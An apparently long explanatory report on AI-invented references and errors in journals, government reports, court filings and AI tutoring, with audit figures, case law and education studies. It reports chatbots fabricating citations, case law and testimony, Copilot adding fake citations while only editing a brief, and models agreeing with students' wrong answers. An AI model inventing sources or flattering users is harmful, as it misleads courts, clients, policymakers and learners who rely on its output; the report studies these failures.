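Citing someone for a work that doesn't exist can also misrepresent their views. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work. Most people cited this way probably never find out, like the private citizens whom chatbots falsely accuse of crimes.

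Readers and editors lose time even when they are not fooled. Spending ten minutes looking for each of the estimated 146,932 works would take about 24,000 hours. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. She now checks suspicious references by hand, which she did not do before 2025.

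Scholarly indexes can make an invented work look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. A researcher who looks up a doubtful reference may find such an entry and stop searching.

Copying can also cause audits to miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so once enough authors copy an invented reference, this method no longer counts it as invented. The papers that repeat the reference may also become training text for later language models, which could then reproduce it because it appears there several times.

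### Whether a false reference makes a finding false

A paper can report a sound experiment and still cite a work that does not exist. The *International Dental Journal* paper that miscited Cabanac was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. One of its authors said that a chatbot had suggested the bad reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

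Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik argue that the response to an invented reference should depend on its role in the paper. In a review article or a study of publication patterns, the references are the data, so inventing one amounts to inventing data. In the introduction to a laboratory study, a reference may only give background, and the results would be the same without it. Topaz similarly favours correction when one or two incidental references are false, and retraction when the conclusions depend on false references.

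Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. They argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions would make others check more carefully.

Their argument justifies a deterrent better than it justifies a judgement on the findings. An invented reference shows that a paper's authors did not read the source they cite, which is a reason to check the rest of their work but not proof that their measurements are wrong. Some evidence links invented references to other problems in a paper. In August 2025, the invented-reference rate was 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, several times the rate in those they accepted. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often than not reflect wider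 problems with a paper.

The objection is therefore right about many individual papers, and nobody should count the 2,810 affected papers as 2,810 false findings. It is a weaker defense of the invented references themselves. A reader who wants to know why an experiment used a certain dose, and finds that the cited study does not exist, loses the evidence for that choice even if the experiment worked.

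### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators are not there to audit reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions get past them. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions in PubMed Central. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after peer review and editing.

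Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, says his company's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Shockman sells the software, and the two groups of papers may differ in other ways. But his figure could be consistent with the 85.3%, which covers only preprints that journals later published. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

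Publishers respond differently to invented references. Springer Nature withdraws the submission. Taylor & Francis returns it to the author and usually rejects it if the problem is more than minor. PLOS does not automatically treat an invented reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. *The Lancet*'s editors reject papers with inappropriate invented references, even papers they had begun to accept, Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*.

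arXiv has gone further and introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit invented references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, count this among the more rigorous responses but consider current measures unreliable overall. A ban gives authors a strong reason to spend an hour checking their list. It can work only when somebody notices the reference, however, and most have so far gone unnoticed. It may also deter newcomers less than established researchers, who have more to lose. On arXiv, 32% of the last authors who cited untraceable works had no publications before 2023.

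Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, wants instead to reduce the demand for references by having journals and conferences stop requiring detailed discussions of earlier work and accept an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search. This would remove a reason to pad a bibliography, and it fits Davis and Mahmoud's finding that stricter citation demands are associated with more invalid references. But reviewers would have to judge the quality of the search, and readers would lose the author's account of how the new result relates to older ones.

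### Automated checkers

Topaz's team recommends checking references before peer review, which requires software that rarely flags real references. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 correct and 33 with problems, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Correct references flagged, out of 71 |
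|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the correct references. In ordinary use, where few references are invented, false alarms would make up a much larger share of its flags. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references, 27 of them invented, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. At the rates in this test, RefChecker would catch about 26 of the invented references and flag about 5,000 real ones. Three documents are too few to predict a tool's performance on every journal, but they show why a person still has to check the results.

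Other tools seem to do better. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports an accuracy of 97.2% for the tool CiteAudit. If CiteAudit were wrong about 2.8% of real references, it would still raise about 280 false alarms in the same 10,000. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the AI conference ICLR and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged reference, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed that a reference was invented.

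Some of the false alarms occur because software extracts references from a PDF, where a line break or an unusual style can garble a title. Journals could avoid much of this by asking authors for a DOI and filling in the rest from the official record. Older books and articles in small journals often have no DOI, so a person would still have to check those. A real DOI also doesn't show that the paper supports the claim it is cited for.

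### Few corrections so far

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. The team had not yet published its results, so many publishers may not have known about the invented references. The figure is better evidence that journals had missed the problem than that they refuse to fix it.

The known retractions came between two and ten months after publication. The journal *China Population and Development Studies* withdrew a paper on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, two months after publishing it. *PNAS* retracted the commentary with Copilot's references in July 2026, more than nine months after it appeared. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on biased algorithms in May 2026 and also found signs that someone had manipulated the paper's peer review.

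Invented references may take more than one attempt to correct, even when the author is willing. According to Retraction Watch (2026), a librarian found that 12 of the 14 works cited in a Springer Nature journal article on bowel surgery did not exist. The author said she had submitted the wrong list. Her first replacement contained more non-existent works, but the works in her second were real.

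## Invented sources in government reports and court filings

Readers can blame a citation to a nonexistent study on a careless author when it appears in a journal article, but in a government report the claim it supports becomes a government finding. A newspaper may then quote the ministry, and a school board may quote the newspaper, and neither is likely to check the reference list. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

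### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, issued a report on the causes of chronic disease in children. It cited more than 500 studies. Kennard and Manto (2025), in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, found seven that did not appear to exist. According to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*, the problem citations were about children's screen time, medication and anxiety. One researcher named as an author said she had studied anxiety in children but had not written the cited paper.

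Seven in 500 is 1.4%, about five times the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers that year. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues". Within hours the White House had posted a new version. NOTUS reports that it replaced five of the seven citations with completely different references and two with real studies by the same authors. A health department spokesperson said the substance of the report "remains the same", according to EHN's *White House quietly updates MAHA report that included non-existent study citations*.

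That defence is weaker than it sounds. If someone can replace a claim's source in an afternoon without changing the claim, the claim probably did not come from the original source. It may still be true, but the original reference gave readers no reason to think so.

Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, writes that the corrections introduced new errors, and that several researchers whose real studies were cited disputed that their work supported the report's conclusions. Misrepresented studies could matter more than the seven invented ones, because checking that each study exists would not reveal the problem. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, told *The Washington Post* that nobody could use the report for policymaking (CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*). The administration stood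 by the report. There is no sign that it changed any policy because of the invented studies, or that any policy had depended on them.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's cabinet had approved a draft national policy on AI by 1 April 2026, and the communications department published it on 10 April. The public had until 10 June to comment, according to the African News Agency (2026). The news outlet News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", ITWeb (2026) reports. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious.

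The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He rejected the kind of excuse the White House had offered, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility. A government notice of 12 June formally withdrew the whole document, not just the reference list.

The invented references delayed the policy. Its proposals may still have been sensible, but a department that had not checked its sources could hardly ask the public to trust its reading of them. Malatsi could also withdraw a draft more easily than the White House could have withdrawn a finished report that it had promoted.

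### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

The problem in courts became widely known in 2023, when two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations.

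Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Courts care about this because a lawyer's argument has to rest on existing law or on an honest case for changing it.

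Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started a database in April 2025 of legal decisions involving material made up by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on such material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed or connected with AI.

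It is therefore a count of court decisions, not of errors or punishments. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them, and lawyers were involved in 587. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension. Among entries that gave a dollar figure, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

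Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem in the courts. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI models. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because more third-quarter cases may still be added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions.

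Lawyers may also get better models sooner than people who represent themselves do. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that hallucination rates on legal tasks are probably not improving in free and low-cost models. Those are the models that people who can't afford a lawyer are most likely to use.

### A father loses his appeal

The Nebraska Supreme Court's March 2026 opinion in *Prososki v. Regan* shows how an invented citation can hurt a client who did not write it. A divorced father was appealing a decree that limited his time with his child and awarded his former wife $60,000 and $16,616. His lawyer filed a brief on 31 July 2025. Less than four weeks later, the former wife's lawyer asked the court to strike the brief and attached a chart of its false citations.

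The court's chart lists 20 problem citations, of which only four are to fictitious cases. Most of the others attach invented quotations or holdings to real cases, statutes and court rules, or give the wrong volume and page. The brief repeatedly cited "Kennedy v. Kennedy" as authority that Nebraska law favours joint custody. A real case has the same name and year, but it does not discuss parenting time, and Nebraska law favours no particular arrangement.

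The judges struck the brief, dismissed the father's appeal and referred his lawyer for discipline. The father might have lost anyway, since part of his argument depended on law that did not exist. But he lost the chance to have a court consider a properly argued appeal, which is firmer evidence of harm than there is for either government report. His former wife had to pay a lawyer to check the citations.

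Penalties don't reliably reflect how much damage an error did, because courts often punish what the lawyer did afterwards. Judge Castel based the fine he imposed partly on the lawyers' decision to "double down". In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a Cleveland lawyer who was dishonest about four invented cases was suspended indefinitely, but she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts.

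In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon ruled on a correction similar to the White House's. The lawyers deleted the fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill. The White House, unlike the lawyers, supplied real sources, but by the court's reasoning it would also have had to reconsider each claim.

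### A court order based on invented judgments

An invented case does the most damage when a judge accepts it. The OECD's *Supreme Court Flags Use of AI-Generated Fake Judgments in Indian Trial Court* (2026) reports that a trial court in India relied on judgments that did not exist in a civil dispute. India's Supreme Court warned that a judge who does this commits misconduct, and began to examine who should be held accountable. The OECD's summary is marked as AI-generated, so its details are less reliable than its account of the Supreme Court's concern.

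A judge can reject a false citation in one side's brief, but if it appears in a court order, it becomes part of the basis for the ruling, and the losing party has to obey the order or pay for an appeal. A later lawyer can then cite the order for a rule that no court had laid down before, and anyone who checks that citation will find a real order.

### Why courts notice

In a court case, the opposing side gains by finding errors. In *Prososki*, the former wife's lawyer used the false citations to get the appeal dismissed. An opposing firm also found the errors in a filing by the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which then apologised (OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing*, 2026). In a patent case against the retailer Overstock, the company's lawyers pointed out the false citations, and the judge refused to let the other side file a corrected version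 (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*). Nobody has a comparable stake in checking the footnotes of a health report, and journalists found the errors in both government documents after publication.

Legal citations are also easier to check than most academic ones. A citation such as "312 Neb. 136" gives the volume and page where the decision begins, so if another case is there, the citation is wrong. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that compare citations with real court records. Invented testimony can be checked against the trial record. A lawyer in New Mexico filed a murder appeal containing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*), and the record could show that no officer had given it.

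Judges can demand an explanation for false citations in a court filing, whereas readers of a government report can complain but cannot make the ministry say under oath where a reference came from. Georgia's Supreme Court noticed false citations in a prosecutor's filings in a murder case and raised them at the hearing. It later barred her from appearing before it for six months, as ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports.

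These advantages are weaker when neither side has a lawyer. Princeton CITP notes that people representing themselves lack free access to all published opinions, which limits what they or an AI checker can verify. The counts of 2,334 court cases and five government incidents don't show that courts catch a larger share of the errors, because courts receive far more documents than ministries publish. The argument from incentives is persuasive, but nobody has checked a random sample of court filings and government reports.

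### Whether AI wrote the false citation

A false citation does not prove that someone used AI. People also misremember case names, copy page numbers wrongly and cite papers they have not read. In Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, or 79%, list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". One "Implied" entry is *Hill v. Oklahoma*, from July 2025. Charlotin quotes the judge as writing that the lawyer may have used AI, "or otherwise counsel produced exceptionally sloppy work".

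The claim that AI invented the references in the government reports is also an inference. The White House declined to say whether it had used AI, although *The Washington Post* found signs that AI had generated several of the citations. Malatsi called AI "the most plausible explanation" (Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026)). GPTZero found that only five of 45 citations in a 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG accurately matched their sources, but the AI Incident Database lists the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

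*State v. Smith*, a Nebraska case decided on 4 December 2026, shows how such an inference can become a statistic. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the state's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they had come from, but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The judges did not determine the citations' origin, but they removed them and the arguments attached to them, and referred her for discipline.

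An AI incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 documented incidents. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Newswire.nz, which identified the discrepancy, could not tell whether a person or a program had made the mistake, and had received no reply from the company. One of the tracker's screening steps requires an exact quotation from the judgment, but an exact quotation may not support the category assigned to the case.

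The lawyer's denial does not settle whether AI was used either. In *Prososki*, the father's lawyer told the same court that he had not relied on AI, and blamed careless copying and a cracked laptop screen. In April 2026, after the court had dismissed the appeal, he admitted in an affidavit that he had used AI, according to local television reports cited by Vaquill. Other denials may be sincere but wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a lawyer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot only to improve the writing in his brief. Copilot added two invented citations, and he filed the brief without noticing them.

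Courts largely don't need to establish whether a language model invented a citation. The Nebraska judges held in *Prososki* that the existing rules apply to fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not", since a lawyer has to check a citation whatever its source. Anyone measuring the harm done by language models has more need to know whether a model produced the false citations.

Software that detects AI writing is not yet reliable enough to settle individual cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that, depending on its settings, flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. After calibrating their detectors, the researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from that year, up from almost none in 2022. This does not show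 how often AI misleads courts, because an AI-assisted complaint may contain no errors.

The researchers calibrated the detectors partly on filings from Charlotin's database, assuming that mistakes so bad must have come from AI. This is probably true of most of them, since many closely resemble the inventions in *Mata*. But the database includes cases like *Hill*, in which the judge was not sure, so some of the examples of AI writing used to calibrate the detectors may be the work of careless humans.

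## Errors in teaching and learning

A student who asks a chatbot to explain a statistical test may miss its errors, because judging the explanation requires the knowledge the student is trying to acquire. Errors in legal citations are easier to catch, because a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation and the opposing lawyer has a reason to do so.

Chatbots can also harm learning even when their answers are correct, because students who copy answers instead of working them out miss the practice. More accurate models would leave students with fewer false beliefs but would not solve this problem.

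### How many errors learners notice

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues tested whether learners notice a chatbot's mistakes, using an introductory statistics chatbot they had programmed to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They still had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

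Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which rarely helps a beginner. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors, while non-native English speakers and those with little chatbot experience caught fewer.

Students do much better when asked to look for errors in a subject they have studied. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions written by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time, but also rejected the right ones 21% of the time. At those rates, if 5 in every 100 solutions were wrong, they would reject about 20 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones. Students who were more frequent users of AI judged the solutions less accurately.

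In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary school pupils worked with a robot that used ChatGPT. Most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and pupils who could do the maths themselves were better at it. But expertise does not guarantee that people will spot errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting AI errors, and 44% in complex clinical cases.

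### What wrong answers do to test scores

In the statistics experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not. The drop was larger for people who knew less about the subject. But all participants answered these problems while using the chatbot, so the scores don't show how much of the false information they remembered later.

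Two other experiments tested people after the tutoring, with less alarming results. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) assigned 252 people to receive maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or no feedback. People whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, so they probably noticed the errors and worked out the answers themselves.

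The group that received a mixture of right and wrong feedback did not improve significantly. People may find it harder to notice that a tutor is unreliable when it is sometimes right than when it is always wrong, but with only about 63 people in each group, the difference in results could be due to chance. The experiment did not test a tutor that is only occasionally wrong, which is the kind most students use.

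*From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied real AI errors instead of planted ones. Physics students took a test, then discussed their mistakes with GPT-4o, having been warned that it could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. On a second test immediately afterwards, they averaged 73.2%, compared with 62.7% for students who had talked to the AI about the history of physics.

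Graders found at least one false statement in nearly 20% of the physics conversations and a wrong explanation of the main concept in 11%. Yet students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or wrongly. Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking through a problem matters more than the explanation. This is plausible, but only about 90 conversations contained a wrong explanation of the main concept, so the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points. It also cannot show whether the warning helped, because no group discussed the same physics without the warning.

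### Wrong answers or copying

The best-known evidence that chatbots can harm learning comes from a study at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) followed nearly a thousand students through four 90-minute maths sessions. After the teacher's review, students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without help.

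Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, a teacher-supplied list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. In the table, each chatbot's score is the average for the classes without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
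|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points. Students who used it did not think they had learned less.

GPT Base was also often wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it to solve the 57 practice problems. Its reasoning was faulty in 42% of the answers and its arithmetic in 8%.

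Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from students copying answers. Each exam problem had a similar practice problem, so they could compare exam results with GPT Base's error rate on the matching one. GPT Base's reasoning errors badly lowered students' practice scores but had no statistically significant effect on their exam scores. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although students should have found them easier to catch. Most students also just asked for the answer.

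Wrong answers may account for more of the loss than this conclusion suggests. When the estimated effect of each kind of error is multiplied by how often it occurred, wrong answers account for about 2 of the roughly 5.5 points lost. But the margins of error are so wide that the true share could be anywhere from none of the loss to most of it.

Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor cannot show whether wrong answers made students do worse on the exam, because GPT Tutor both prevented errors and withheld answers. A better test would add a chatbot that readily gives students the right answer. If its users still did worse, wrong answers could not be the cause.

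*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also suggests that students lose practice when they use generative AI. It used records from the learning platform ALEKS and found that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

### Accuracy on school and university questions

Models have improved since 2023, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still found many errors, especially on questions with diagrams. Weijers and colleagues tested GPT-4o on their 30 physics questions. It got 59% right with written descriptions of the pictures and 49% with the original pictures. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 scored 83%.

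Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard tests of physics concepts. It got 76% right in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts, so a student who asked again to check would have gotten the same wrong answer.

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate how well the best chatbots now do. But not every student or school uses the best model. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that smaller models struggled to answer university multiple-choice questions reliably.

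### Marking and feedback

A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge a student's attempt at it, because judging the attempt also requires following the student's reasoning. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up, distinguishes a missed error, such as praising a student who wrote that 7 × 8 = 54, from a false error, in which the chatbot marks a correct answer as wrong.

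Models may miss errors partly because they tend to agree with the user. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes a test of five models in a simulated lesson. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

Language models also struggle to spot bad reasoning behind a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails on most other fractions. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested whether models could find such misconceptions in real answers from the maths platform Eedi. Even the best model raised about four false alarms for every misconception it found, so a teacher who relied on it would mostly be checking pupils who had understood.

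*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that students would easily notice from convincing ones. In one case the model rejected "0.30€" for "30 cents", which would annoy a student but probably not mislead them. A fluent but wrong explanation of a statistical concept is more dangerous. Many of the faulty explanations left out something the course required but were not plainly false.

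Law is harder to mark than arithmetic because a good answer can take many forms. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes a 2023 test of a chatbot called SmartTest in a criminal law course. When students analysed short scenarios, for example to decide whether someone was guilty of theft, 40 to 54% of conversations contained inaccurate or misleading feedback. For simpler questions with short answers, the rate was 6 to 27%. These are shares of whole conversations, so the error rate for each piece of feedback was lower.

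The researchers later replayed the failed exchanges with newer models, including GPT-4.5, and these were not consistently better. This suggests that some of the problems persisted into 2025, but a test of only old failures cannot give an error rate for the newer models.

These tests provide little evidence about history lessons based on original sources, in which a model could get every date right and still misquote or invent a letter. Models are probably also weak in minority languages and on local curricula, because they have less text to learn from. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting audit, answers were accurate and complete much less often in Spanish than in English, and Spanish is far more widely written than Welsh or Basque. A local exam board may also require a particular method or set text, so a pupil can lose marks for an explanation that is correct elsewhere.

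### Lesson material and requests for invented books

A teacher who asks AI to write a worksheet usually knows enough to correct it, as a KQED article points out. Its author had to enter a correct algebra answer three times before Khan Academy's chatbot accepted it. The article also raises concerns about AI-written quizzes and lesson plans, but describes learning directly from a chatbot as riskier for children. However, an error that the teacher misses reaches the whole class, and pupils have even less reason to doubt a worksheet than a chatbot. Teachers are most likely to miss errors when they cover a subject they did not study.

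*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes the safeguards in Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from the British organisation Oak National Academy. Aila's instructions keep its material in line with the curriculum, and it encourages teachers to review each lesson before using it. Other safeguards block attacks on the system and screen for unsafe content, but these do little to catch factual errors such as a wrong date. Much of the protection against such errors therefore depends on how carefully teachers review the lessons.

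Librarians and archivists get requests for works that a chatbot has invented. A published book normally appears in some catalogue, so a librarian who cannot find a title can be fairly sure that it does not exist. An archivist may find this harder, because many archives catalogue boxes or files instead of individual documents. A letter may exist without its own entry, so the archivist may have to search the box.

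But such a request can prevent the greater harm of citing an invented book, because the student learns that the book does not exist.

### AI tutors that improve learning

Despite these errors, several experiments have found that students learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who could use AI, mostly ordinary ChatGPT, scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Students took both tests without AI. Any false answers they believed would have lowered their scores, so the gains already account for that harm.

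The gains faded for students who had AI write the essay for them, but these students chose to use it that way and may have differed from the others. Only 9% of AI users used it mainly to do the work for them, whereas most of the Turkish students just asked for answers. This difference could help explain why ordinary chatbots had opposite effects in the two experiments.

Purpose-built AI tutors have also done well. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which university physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from active-learning classes, at least in the short term. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils tutored by Google's LearnLM overcame their misconceptions about as often as those with a human tutor, and did better on new topics. But human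 experts supervised LearnLM, so the trial does not show how pupils would do if nobody checked its messages.

The benefits of AI tutoring can be small. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with more than 6,000 American middle-school students. Students did best when the AI was part of a programme that made them keep practising until they had mastered a skill, but even then the gains a week later were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised.

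### Designs that limit errors

GPT Tutor's instructions included a teacher's solution to each problem, which reduced errors. This works well in maths, where the language model can compare a student's answer with a known result. SmartTest also had model answers but still gave faulty feedback, probably because a law student's argument can be sound without resembling the model answer. Writing solutions also takes time, and SmartTest's creators needed a lot of time to refine the instructions and check the output.

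Tutors can also be designed to answer from course material. *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education* describes EduBot, which searches a course's slides, textbook chapters and problem sets and shows the passage it used. This should reduce mismatches with the local curriculum and give students a source to check. But the tutor can still misinterpret the passage, and in earlier experiments few people opened the sources a chatbot gave them. EduBot also asks students what they have tried and withholds the final answer at first, which does more to keep students practicing than to make the tutor's answers accurate.

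In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues found that learners caught more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less. Learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effect on their learning was mixed. Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests introducing chatbots later in a course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

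Teachers can also train students to find mistakes. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends giving them a mix of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and independent ways to check them, such as running the code. The correct answers matter because students who see only wrong ones may learn to reject everything.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, the system secretly rewrote the chatbot's answers to make them wrong until the instructions improved. This gives children practice with plausible errors, but it could also teach them that clear instructions prevent errors, although real models still make mistakes when the instructions are clear.

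*Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning* proposes an exercise in which health care students identify misconceptions written by a model and then "teach" it the correct concepts. The paper found only two quantitative studies of this kind of learning in health care education, so it is not yet clear whether the exercise would help students catch errors they have not been told to look for.
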